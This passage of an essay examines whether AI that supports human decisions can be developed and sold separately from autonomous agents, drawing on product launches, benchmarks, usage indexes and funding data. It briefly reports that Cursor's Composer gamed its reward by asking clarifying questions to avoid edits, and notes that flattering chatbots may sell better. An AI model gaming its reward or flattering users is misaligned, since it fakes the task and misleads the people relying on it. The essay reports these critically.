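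However, solar power is a better precedent for steering technology than for separating two kinds of it. A better general model improves both assistants and agents, whereas a better solar panel doesn't make a coal furnace more efficient. Drago hopes that assistants will improve faster because they have more individual customers, and because companies can update consumer products more often than the systems they sell to large firms. But assistants' lead would last only in areas where the makers of agents couldn't copy them. He also thought in 2025 that assistants were more useful than agents, which were still unreliable. That advantage has shrunk now that agents can do days of software engineering without help.

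Drago's proposal for powerful narrow systems avoids the problem of a shared model. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and will never be able to run a planning department, however accurate it gets. But few empowerment tools can be so narrow. An AI forecaster or mediator needs knowledge of almost anything people might ask or argue about, and a model with that much general knowledge is also a good basis for an agent.

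### Records of people working with AI

Even a product that keeps people in charge can help developers build one that doesn't, because it records what people do. In Windsurf, the user and the AI work on a shared timeline where each can see what the other does. Cognition explains that developers can see from this which steps the model completes alone and which still need a person, and so decide what to improve next. It expects such collaboration to fill an "intermediate period" before models can do everything independently. VentureBeat describes the core idea as gradually moving tasks from humans to AI.

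The makers of Cursor, another code editor, train a model directly on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, checks that it hasn't got worse and releases the new version. In one comparison, the AI's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Those gains are small, but the company can repeat the cycle several times a day. It expects future versions to work in the background for hours before returning to the user, and it is adapting the training for these longer tasks. Programmers who correct the assistant today may therefore be helping to train an agent that needs less correction.

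In April 2026 Meta told employees about a programme to collect such records by logging their keystrokes and mouse movements. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a spokesman saying that agents meant to help people with everyday tasks need examples of how people use computers. Some employees feared that the recordings would help Meta build AI to replace them. Both could be right, since a recording of someone filling in an expenses form would be useful for either purpose.

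More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta then let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. It suspended the programme after an engineer found that the data, including private conversations, was accessible across the company. Meta hasn't said whether it trained any model on the recordings, so it's unknown whether they were used to replace anyone.

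The dispute does suggest a way to keep assistance from feeding automation, which is to control who may train on the records. An employer could promise not to, or a law could require consent. Drago's company wants to build models that learn from one person's data and that only this person controls. The same knowledge of how someone works could then help them compete instead of helping their employer do without them. (Drago would profit from this future, as Barnett would from his.)

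### Models built for interaction

The best attempt so far to develop collaboration separately comes from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company whose stated mission is to extend human will and judgement. In May 2026, its *Interaction Models* presented a model trained from scratch to work with people in real time. The company thinks people often drop out of the process because the interface gives them no way to take part, even though the work still needs them. In most real work, users can't specify everything in advance and walk away.

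A conventional voice assistant does nothing until the user has finished speaking, and it takes in nothing new while it replies unless someone interrupts it. A simpler program usually guesses from pauses when the user has finished. The new model instead repeatedly processes 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and then produces 200 milliseconds of output. Silences, interruptions and overlapping speech are part of the sequence it processes, so it can learn when to speak as well as what to say.

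A user could ask an interaction model to interrupt when they say something wrong, or to point out a bug while they are typing. By contrast, a conventional assistant asked to count push-ups might agree and then stay silent, because it is waiting for the user to speak again. When a problem needs longer thought, the interaction model passes the whole conversation to a background model, which can search, use tools and plan. The interaction model keeps talking to the user and brings in the results as they arrive.

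The model has 276 billion parameters, the numbers it adjusts in training, but uses only 12 billion at a time. The company has larger models that are still too slow for live conversation. It published these results alongside those of rivals from OpenAI and Google:

| Test | Thinking Machines Lab's model | GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | GPT-realtime-2.0, highest reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning |
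|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying | 0.40 seconds | 1.18 seconds | 1.63 seconds | 0.57 seconds |
| Coping with interruptions and background speech (FD-bench v1.5) | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| Intelligence and following spoken instructions (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 26.8% |
| Answering spoken reasoning questions (BigBench Audio) | 75.7%, or 96.5% with the background model | 71.8% | 96.6% | 71.3% |
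| Answering questions about video (QIVD) | 54.0% | 57.5% | 58.2% | 54.7% |

The OpenAI results are good evidence that interaction is a separate skill. More reasoning raised GPT-realtime-2.0's score on the spoken questions from 71.8% to 96.6%, but barely changed how well it handled interruptions. A developer who works only on reasoning may therefore make little progress on interaction. But the company's own model matched OpenAI's best reasoning score only when it could use the background model, which works much like an autonomous agent. The tests also use recorded audio and video, so they can't measure whether people make better decisions with the model's help.

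Some of the gains would also improve autonomous systems. A sense of elapsed time and the ability to react to video would help a robot in a warehouse. Fluent conversation would help a company replace its call-centre staff, even if callers found the software pleasant to use. Thinking Machines Lab calls agentic intelligence "an essential capability" and also wants to advance it. Its *Inkling* (2026) introduced an open-weight model that the lab promotes partly for agentic coding.

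But the benefits aren't equal. An agent that works alone overnight gains little from knowing that its user has paused to think. Better interaction can also reduce the incentive to remove people. When AI does its part of the ten-hour planning decision 100 times faster, skipping the officer's one-hour review makes the decision about 12 times faster. If talking to the model let the officer do an equally careful review in half an hour (an invented figure), skipping the review would make the decision only about 6.6 times faster, though that would still be a strong incentive.

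### Whether training can make a model support agency

Developers can also reward a model for leaving decisions to its users. *HumanAgencyBench* measures six kinds of behaviour that its creators think support agency. For each kind, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote and rated 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers picked 500 varied ones from the best 2,000. They sent these to 25 chatbots. Another model, o3, scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault on a list.

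In one test, a student asked for help understanding why a statistic kept falling, but didn't want a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment, and earned full marks. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored zero.

| Behaviour | What the user does | Average score | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% | 12 older models under 10%; four of the newest between 62% and 81% |
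| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd preference, such as a love of palindromes, that will cost them something | 42.1% | Meta 56.2%, Anthropic 25.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% | xAI highest, at 50.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the chatbot to make a major life decision | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5%, xAI 17.8% |
| Encourage learning | Wants guidance without the answer | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus 62.0%, GPT-5 42.9% |
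| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 93.5%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7% |

The large differences suggest that developers' choices matter, and that these behaviours don't simply improve as models become more capable. Even among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 48.8% on deferring important decisions while GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. But supporting agency requires several different behaviours, so a developer can't increase it as a single quality. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting odd preferences. A chatbot has to go along with a user's love of palindromes, but resist when the user wants it to decide whether they should quit their job.

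A model can also score well for the wrong reason. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Its editing fell sharply until they changed the reward. Good clarifying questions are also useful for agents, since an agent needs less supervision once its owner has explained what they want.

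The test has other limits. It covers replies to single messages, which were all in English and written by AI, and the newest models it tested date from 2025. The researchers asked 468 people to mark some of the replies. The o3 model's marks agreed moderately with the people's average, and more closely than individual people's marks typically agreed with one another. That makes o3 a reasonable substitute for these markers, but it doesn't show that users of high-scoring chatbots gain more control over their lives. The researchers warn developers not to train models to maximise the scores.

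### Applications, paradigms and how long a lead could last

Forethought distinguishes between speeding up an application, such as a fact-checker, and speeding up a paradigm, an approach to building AI that many applications share. Its example of a paradigm is building agents from language models and surrounding software, which makes them easier to inspect than agents trained as a single system. These would be safer but would still be agents. Interaction models come closer to a paradigm that favours human decisions.

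Backing a paradigm could have more lasting effects than backing an application, because later developers build on existing foundations. It is also harder, because rich companies tend to develop the leading paradigms and a rival would need a lot of money. A rival paradigm might also speed up AI in general more than a single application would. Forethought thinks outsiders could more realistically help a promising young approach get enough investment for a serious trial. It acknowledges that the line between applications and paradigms is blurry, since an application in one generation can become the foundation of the next. Coding assistants have followed something like this path, from completing a line of code to building simple apps.

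It is almost impossible to develop general models as advisers without also developing them as agents, because whatever makes a model a better adviser tends to make it a better agent. Training can make models behave differently, but the difference lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on maintaining social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. If interaction models prove useful, their makers might keep a lead for a model generation or two, until the makers of agents copy whatever improves their own models.

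A product can be designed from the start to leave decisions to people, and funders can pay for interfaces, data and tests that support this. That might keep the two kinds of AI separate for months or a few years, unless the customer changes the settings sooner. An organisation's rules can last for decades, as the requirement for two airline pilots has, but they separate only the uses of AI, not its development. A council could keep requiring its officers to make decisions even if every laboratory built only agents, but it would then have to adapt software designed to work without officers.

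## Which kind of AI buyers pay for, and how fast each spreads

The same general model can work as an adviser or an agent, so customers strongly influence which use grows. An employer who buys AI mostly wants more work done for less money and may have no view about human agency. Which use sells better therefore depends first on how much assistance and replacement are each worth to employers.

### What an employer would pay

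Suppose a job costs an employer $100,000 a year. A tool that raises the worker's output by 30% produces about $30,000 of extra work a year, so the employer should pay at most that much for it annually. A system that does the whole job could be worth up to $100,000 a year. A developer who could build either would therefore earn more per job by building the system that replaces the worker.

But AI can assist far more jobs than it can replace. With a 30% gain, tools for ten workers are worth as much as systems that replace three workers, so the total values match at about 3.3 assisted jobs for each replaced one, or 1 ÷ *g* for any gain *g*. If all jobs pay the same and every worker AI can't replace gets the tool, the total values match when AI can replace a share *g* ÷ (1 + *g*) of all jobs.

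**Illustration: when assistance and replacement are worth the same**

| Gain in output from the tool | Assisted jobs needed to match one replaced job | Share of all jobs replaced when the totals match |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 23% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

If AI can replace 50 workers out of 1,000, replacement is worth up to $5 million a year, and assisting the other 950 with the 30% tool is worth up to $28.5 million. If AI can replace 400, replacement is worth up to $40 million and assistance only up to $18 million. Assistance is therefore the bigger market only while the share of jobs AI can fully do stays below a threshold, which better tools would raise. These figures are upper limits on prices, and competition between sellers would push actual prices well below them.

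At present, assistance probably has the bigger market. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 American businesses that use its Claude models and heard of few layoffs. Only two of the businesses had eliminated jobs outright, according to the Chinese site Huxiu (*A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录*, 2026). By contrast, Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) estimates that people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of occupations. A task counts once it has appeared in Claude's records, even if most people in the occupation still do it themselves, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all workers use Claude.

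However, employers don't separate the two uses as neatly as the wage comparison does. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models each job as a bundle of tasks, some of which AI may automate, some it may assist with and some it may not affect. An agent that took over 23% of someone's work would free enough time to raise their output by 30%, so the employer should pay the same $30,000 for it as for a tool that helps with every task but leaves all the decisions to the worker. The employer in the example would pay the higher price only for AI that does the whole job, and has no financial reason to favour AI that leaves decisions with the worker.

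An employer can also use assistance to employ fewer people. With the 30% tool, ten workers can do the work of 13, or about 7.7 workers can do the work of ten. The tool is worth $30,000 per user either way. Two-thirds of the businesses Anthropic interviewed had reduced hiring because of AI, according to Huxiu, and nine had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. One start-up said it would need four times as many staff without AI. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety, so these figures don't describe the whole economy.

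Workers who keep their jobs may still gain little control from a productivity tool. Among the uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% directly benefited employees. Only 1% gave anyone more rest. One executive found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Delegating had given them some agency, but only while they could keep the savings hidden.

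### Companies that sell collaboration

Some investors are nevertheless betting large sums on AI that works with people. Humans&, a start-up founded by former Anthropic, xAI and Google researchers, raised a $480 million seed round in January 2026, when it was three months old, at a valuation of $4.48 billion. A seed round is normally a company's first and smallest. *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation* (Bowden, 2026), whose headline appears to misstate the valuation, lists Nvidia, Google Ventures and Jeff Bezos among the investors. The company wants to strengthen people's contribution at work instead of replacing it. It planned software to help people work together, using models that ask users questions and remember the answers.

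Humans& released its first model, Persimmon, on 10 September 2026, according to the job site Simplify. Persimmon simulates group chats, and the company tests whether its messages have a human rhythm and whether it can pass for a person in a group conversation. It scored 60.7% for coherence over 80 turns, against 98.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Knowing how groups talk could help a developer build a good mediator, although imitating a group is different from helping one reach a decision. The same skill could also help someone flood a real discussion with invented participants. Simplify adds that a valuation this high requires product revenue by 2027.

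Thinking Machines Lab, the maker of the interaction models, raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, reports that the company isn't trying to make money from Inkling, the model it released in July. The company's revenue came from Tinker, a tool developers use to customise AI models. One customer, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, uses Tinker to make AI better at financial tasks. Bridgewater could use the improved model to advise its analysts or to replace some of them, so even this revenue is poor evidence of demand for collaboration.

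Neither Humans& nor Thinking Machines Lab appears to have published sales figures. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code, its programming agent, then about a year old, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. That is slightly more than the $2.48 billion that investors put into the other two companies in the rounds above, and the gap is probably wider now because Claude Code's use has grown rapidly since. Some of its revenue comes from programmers who check every change, so not all of it is spending on AI that acts alone.

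The comparison also leaves out the money people spend on ordinary chatbots, which provide a great deal of assistance. Collaboration may sell best as a feature of a product people already have. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) reports that OpenAI let up to 20 people share a conversation with ChatGPT, which then had 800 million weekly users. A start-up that sells group software has to persuade a whole team to adopt something new, while OpenAI only had to add a button. OpenAI could therefore spread assistance faster than any start-up, but it can also add an agent to the same chat.

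### What the Anthropic Economic Index measures

The most detailed public evidence on how people use AI is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports based on records of Claude use. The Index divides conversations into five types, grouped under automation and augmentation. Automation covers "directive" conversations, in which someone hands over a task such as translating a document, and "feedback loops", in which they ask for successive changes, such as an edit to an email and then a more casual version. Augmentation covers working on a task with Claude over several turns, asking it to check something, and asking it to explain something.

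On Claude.ai, the consumer chat service, the split between augmentation and automation has stayed close to even. The first Index, in early 2025, classed 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation, VentureBeat reported. By September 2025 automation had risen to about 50%. Augmentation then rose to 52% in November and 53% in February 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land.

Businesses that build Claude into their own software through an API, a connection between programs, delegate much more. In September 2025 Anthropic classed 77% of this business use as automation. The share fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026, but businesses' preferences may have had little to do with the drop. PPC Land attributes it to a change in how workflows are classified. Claude Code, which now accounts for much of the API's traffic, breaks each programming job into many small requests,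 and the Index counts these as separate tasks. One large delegated job could therefore be recorded as a series of exchanges in which Claude checks and revises its own work.

The almost unchanged split in the chat figures can also hide a move towards delegation among professionals. Anthropic's March report describes programming work shifting from collaborative conversations on Claude.ai to more automated use through the API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. A programmer who used to discuss code with Claude and now leaves the whole job to Claude Code drops out of the chat statistics. Meanwhile, newcomers were asking about sports results and home repairs, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations.

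The Index classifies conversations by their form, which doesn't show who made the decision. Suppose a planning officer asks Claude to check a refusal she has drafted, reads that the reasoning looks weak, and approves the application instead. The Index would count this as augmentation whether she thought about the advice for an hour or followed it at once. It would count a request for a more casual email as automation, even if the person rejected three versions and kept full control of the result. To measure deference, researchers would have to plant bad advice and count how often people followed it.

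In its latest edition, the June report, Anthropic (2026) puts more weight on a different measure. It used an AI classifier to rate how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work. The average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of this came from people delegating more within the same kind of task, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. For example, people who wrote a blog post in chat or Cowork typically went through 13 rounds with Claude, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human request.

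Part of the gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. With Sonnet, its mid-range model, Claude had 0.26 points more autonomy in Claude Code. Users who wanted to delegate may have chosen Claude Code for that reason, so the product may not have caused all of the difference. Still, the gap suggests that a product's design affects how much people delegate, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build interfaces that keep users involved.

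The seller's incentives, however, favor delegation. People delegated most when producing the kinds of output that used the most computing. For work tasks, a conversation that built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. One app therefore used at least as many tokens as 15 explanations. Anthropic charges API customers by the token, so it earns far more from building an app than from explaining something. Counting conversations gives an app and an explanation equal weight, so it probably overstates augmentation's share of the business.

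Collaboration can also use a lot of computing. In chat and Cowork, tasks from better-paid occupations involved 1.34 times as much output from Claude in each turn as tasks from the worst-paid third of occupations, and 1.53 times as many turns, so users were more involved as well. According to the March report, experienced users worked with Claude over several turns more often than newcomers did, and were much less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction. If people learn from experience that collaboration gives better results, demand for it could grow. But experience may not explain the difference, because people who disliked Claude have already left and early users may always have worked differently.

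### Agents acting without approval of each step

Surveys show that AI agents are common but give less information about how closely people supervise them. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, more than half of businesses use agents for multi-step work, and 86% use coding agents for software that customers or staff rely on. A business would count in both figures even if a person approved every step. Anthropic sells these agents, so its survey warrants some caution.

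Adoption can be quick once a large company decides to go ahead. Constantin (2026) reports in *Uber gives more than 30,000 staff OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent* that Uber extended the agent to its staff in October after a trial with 1,000 people. Only months earlier, Uber's chief technology officer had called for an end to overspending on AI. The rollout increased the number of employees who could delegate work to the agent thirtyfold, though some may rarely use it.

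Better evidence about supervision comes from inside Anthropic, which has gone further with AI than almost any other company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working about six hours for every hour employees worked. The company also produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. The researchers followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

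These employees can't closely follow everything their agents do. Even those in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read all the output. They have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. This resembles the supervision that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted would fill more and more jobs. Much of the agents' work probably still goes ahead without anyone reading it closely.

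People are still part of the process. Agents waiting for human input cause 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*. The agents evidently still stop to ask fairly often, which is also the bottleneck that Gwern described. For a manager who wants faster results, the easiest fix is to let agents ask less, though better interfaces could also help people answer sooner.

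Anthropic's hiring suggests who will keep those decisions. The company has been recruiting a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its hiring managers increasingly look for judgement and the ability to work independently. People who direct agents may have more control over their work than before, while fewer beginners get the chance to direct them. Anthropic makes the agents and its staff know them well, so a hospital or a council would probably take much longer to reach six agent hours per employee hour.

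### What slows each kind down

A replacement system usually costs more to introduce than a tool. It needs access to the employer's records, permission to act on them, and a procedure for cases it can't handle. In Anthropic's interviews, the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles and workplaces around it, which takes longer than buying a licence. Software built with AI also has to be maintained. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard this way but dropped the plan after working out the costs.

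The table below continues the $100,000 example with invented costs. The tool costs $2,000 a year and requires two weeks of training. The replacement system costs $60,000 to connect to the employer's other software and $40,000 a year to run and check.

**Illustration: what the employer gains over three years**

| | Tool that assists | System that replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work each year | $30,000 | $100,000 |
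| Cost in the first year | $6,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost in each later year | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Total gain after one year | $24,000 | $0 |
| Total gain after two years | $52,000 | $60,000 |
| Total gain after three years | $80,000 | $120,000 |

Assuming the replacement works, an employer who looks only one year ahead buys the tool, and one who looks three years ahead buys the replacement. But if the replacement fails, the employer keeps the worker and writes off the $100,000 it spent in the first year. Given that risk, the employer would have to be about 82% sure of success for the replacement to have the higher expected gain over three years. This helps explain why assistance can spread widely first and later lose market share to replacement. Setup costs and risk both fall as suppliers build standard connections and other companies' systems prove reliable, which can change an employer's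 choice even if its preference for delegation stays the same.

Liability adds to the risk. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, although the airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. An employee who relies on bad advice from AI can catch the mistake before it reaches a customer, but an agent that writes to customers directly gives the company no such chance. Where errors are cheap and easy to reverse, as with a draft sales email, companies have less reason to wait. Automated sales and outreach was one of two uses whose share of Claude's API traffic at least doubled in the three months to February 2026. The other was automated trading and market operations, where errors can be very expensive, so caution doesn't always win. (Some of those systems only advise traders.)

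AI that assists people is easy to start using but takes practice to use well. People who had used Claude for at least six months were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference was about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, and four after it also allowed for differences in country, model and purpose. Some of the difference may exist because people who succeeded early were more likely to keep using Claude. But if practice explains even half of it, an employer who judges a tool after two weeks will underrate the tool. Someone who hands over a whole task has less to learn, at least until they need to judge the result.

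Workers also need enough expertise to use the assistance properly. Some law firms now have junior lawyers review AI drafts alongside senior lawyers, because the juniors no longer learn by writing every first draft. This takes senior lawyers' time, and a firm under pressure could save money by dropping the practice. In Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 users, 68% said they were learning more with AI, and those who delegated most reported learning at about the same rate as everyone else. But people are poor judges of their own skills, and Anthropic acknowledges that the answers don't rule out skill erosion.

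People's hopes for AI are also a weak guide to what will spread. Over half of the respondents wanted to collaborate with AI on meaningful work, and just over half wanted it to automate the tedious parts of their jobs. These wishes are compatible, but an employer can buy the automation without providing the meaningful work. The respondents also weren't typical workers, since about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees.

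When someone uses AI carelessly, a tool that helps them can burden everyone else. Huxiu describes what some staff call "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that a heavy user sends to the IT team. The sender saves an hour, but several colleagues each lose part of an hour working out what the document means. At one company, someone announced in the group chat that they wouldn't read colleagues' AI emails. A company can ban such messages, but it first has to notice the time colleagues lose, which the sender's strong productivity figures won't show.

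Tools for groups are the hardest to introduce, because they may be useful only if nearly everyone takes part. Suppose each member of an eight-person committee has a 70% chance of agreeing to try an AI mediator, independently of the others. The chance that all eight agree is only about 6%, and even at 90% each it is 43%. The committee could start with six willing members, but the two who refuse may be the ones who disagree with the rest. By contrast, one member can start using an agent that writes the committee's report without the others taking part.

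## Why tools for public reasoning and coordination attract little money

If one member of an eight-person committee pays for an AI mediator, the other seven get most of the benefit. The problem is much worse when millions of people benefit. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily exclude people who don't pay. A published fact-check is close to a public good, because providing it to a million readers costs little more than providing it to one, and readers can repeat it to friends who didn't pay.

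### Samuelson's condition

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out when a society should pay for a public good. To decide whether a sandwich is worth making, it is enough to compare its cost with its value to the person who eats it. With a public good everyone uses the same one, so the right comparison is between its cost and the sum of its value to everyone. If *n* people benefit, *b*₁ is the benefit to the first person, *b*₂ the benefit to the second and so on, and *C* is the cost, then the good is worth providing when

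*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ > *C*

Suppose a fact-checking service costs $10 million a year and is worth $2 a year to each of 20 million people. The total benefit is $40 million, four times the cost. But nobody would pay more than $2 a year for it, because buyers count only their own benefit. If everyone paid 50 cents, each person would gain $1.50. Yet each would gain even more by letting the others pay, since one person's 50 cents makes almost no difference to whether the service exists.

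A company that sells access to fact-checks can't charge for all of their benefit, because some of it goes to people who never use the service. If the service is worth $2 to each person, with 30 cents coming from reading the fact-checks and $1.70 from living among voters who are harder to fool, the company can charge only for the 30 cents.

**Illustration: paying for a $10 million fact-checking service**

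| Who pays | Money raised |
|---|---|
| One person, up to the full value to them | $2 |
| 2% of the people who benefit, giving $2 each (an invented rate) | $800,000 |
| Everyone, through a 30-cent subscription | $6 million |
| Everyone, through a 50-cent tax | $10 million |

Under Samuelson's condition, a society should also stop expanding the service once the next improvement would cost more than it is worth to everyone together. If another $10 million let the service check twice as many claims, but each person valued the extra checks at only 40 cents, the improvement would be worth $8 million and should not be funded. Someone still has to show that the service is worth $2 to each person.

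### Tools that can find a buyer

Forecasting for traders sells well because traders profit from knowing something before other people do. Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet on future events, have each raised billions of dollars, according to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay by a former top-ranked forecaster. The essay puts betting on such markets at around $500 billion a year and criticizes how much of it is on basketball players and the price of bitcoin in the next five minutes.

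A government deciding how to regulate AI needs forecasts of, for example, how much each possible safeguard would reduce cyberattacks. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, argues in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that prediction markets have no good way to produce such forecasts. Markets also give people little reason to forecast distant or unlikely events. Public debate needs forecasters to explain their forecasts, but a trader who does so publicly gives away an advantage.

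Coordination tools differ in the same way. Two companies in a contract dispute can split the cost of an AI mediator because they get nearly all the benefit. Collecting money from the residents who disagree about the factory site is harder because there are many of them and each gains only a little. Structured transparency, which would check an institution's public claims against its own records, would also require the institution's agreement. The British Post Office probably would not have paid for software that exposed the faults in Horizon, even if the public would have gained a great deal.

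Companies will also improve the reasoning of ordinary chatbots only up to a point. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for forecasting and reasoning tools, predicts that AI companies will fix glaring errors, such as invented court cases, because these put customers off. Subtler biases may survive because they don't reduce sales. Mild flattery may even increase sales, since many users enjoy it. If so, companies would profit from worse reasoning, which is a separate problem from too little funding for better reasoning.

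### The fellowship and the fund that closed

Charities have funded some of the tools that companies won't. Through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, the Future of Life Foundation paid researchers and builders stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks, starting in July 2025, developing tools that help people understand complex situations and act together. Longterm Wiki's *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, an entry on a partly automated reference site, counts 30 fellows and more than 25 projects, and estimates the total cost at $1–2 million. Even the higher figure is less than half a percent of what investors put into the start-up Humans& in its first funding round.

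One project used AI to write Community Notes, the corrections that appear under misleading posts on the social network X if enough users rate them helpful. One of its notes was the first by an AI to win users' approval, and people have viewed its notes over 2.5 million times. The team said early notes reduce the sharing of misleading posts by 25–50%, while late ones have almost no effect, which favours software over slower volunteers. It estimated that extending the tool to TikTok, web browsers and an AI search engine would cost $150,000 to $500,000. In another project, Polis 2.0, about 1,000 Americans cast more than 90,000 votes on statements about AI. They broadly agreed about deepfakes and privacy but split along party lines over regulation.

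One fellow's project, a tool for running many group conversations in parallel, led to a company called Sylience. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter who appears to work on the programme wrote that several of the 2025 projects were continuing, several of them with the foundation's support, but that it was uncertain whether there would be more fellowships. These are respectable results for the money, but viewing figures and demonstrations don't show whether anyone made better decisions, and it is too early to know which tools will last.

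Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the biggest funder of AI safety, had the largest planned funding round for these tools, at $8–10 million. Typical grants would be $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. It wanted AI forecasters, fact-checkers, software that traces a claim to its origin, and tests of whether chatbots flatter their users or contradict themselves. Applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which had given about $15.9 million in 2025, and that it expected to support fewer of the applicants than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, though Coefficient still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through its other funds.

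These reversals are hard on small organisations. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) made free software for estimating uncertain quantities. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, its founder announced that, after about seven years, QURI would stop developing software. Fundraising had been difficult, though QURI mostly asked for much less than $1 million a year. Two funders interested in this kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient's Forecasting Fund, both closed fairly quickly. Another reason for stopping was that the founder had an offer to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind and expected to do more good there.

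QURI could have tried to become a business, but its founder thought the market was small and that pursuing a bigger one would have meant neglecting the researchers the software was for. This fits the public-goods argument fairly well. But the founder also wondered whether a large company would value the software enough to buy it now that language models can do more of the same work, which would be an ordinary commercial weakness.

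### How little of the AI safety budget names this work

Published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the main AI safety funders give. Some of the money appears twice below because funders give to one another.

**Estimated giving to AI safety**

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Closest stated priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Forecasting, now without its own fund |
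| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | None specific to these tools |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | AI resilience, mainly biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Reason and democracy, as a cause separate from AI safety |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | AI that supports freedom or empowers the disempowered |
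| Lightcone Commons, Schmidt Sciences, Manifund and BlueDot Impact together | $16 million | $50 million | None specific to these tools |

The expected total for 2026 is nearly $1.8 billion. Apart from Coefficient's abandoned target, the clearest budget lines for empowerment tools are at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It set aside $2–4 million for projects that use AI to strengthen people's freedom or prevent concentrations of authority, and another $2–4 million for projects that help the disempowered. Even if the maximum of both amounts went to tools, and Coefficient had spent its full $10 million, the sum would be $18 million, or about 1% of the total. Other grants surely support such tools without labeling them, so the true share is probably higher.

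Much more money is available for AI and society more broadly. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes. It later added AI for civil society and philanthropy to its priorities. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each, with community journalism as one of three priorities. Local journalism is a classic public good, and the grantees can choose any AI product or none, but a newspaper might spend its grant on automating sports results rather than on tools for public reasoning.

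Ten large foundations have also promised $500 million over five years through Humanity AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. In September 2026, Humanity AI opened a $10 million call for projects in which workers, students, artists and others decide how AI is built, governed and used (Humanity AI, 2026). The call is open to projects that challenge AI as well as those that build it. Critics of techno-solutionism would approve, because the money can pay for organising people.

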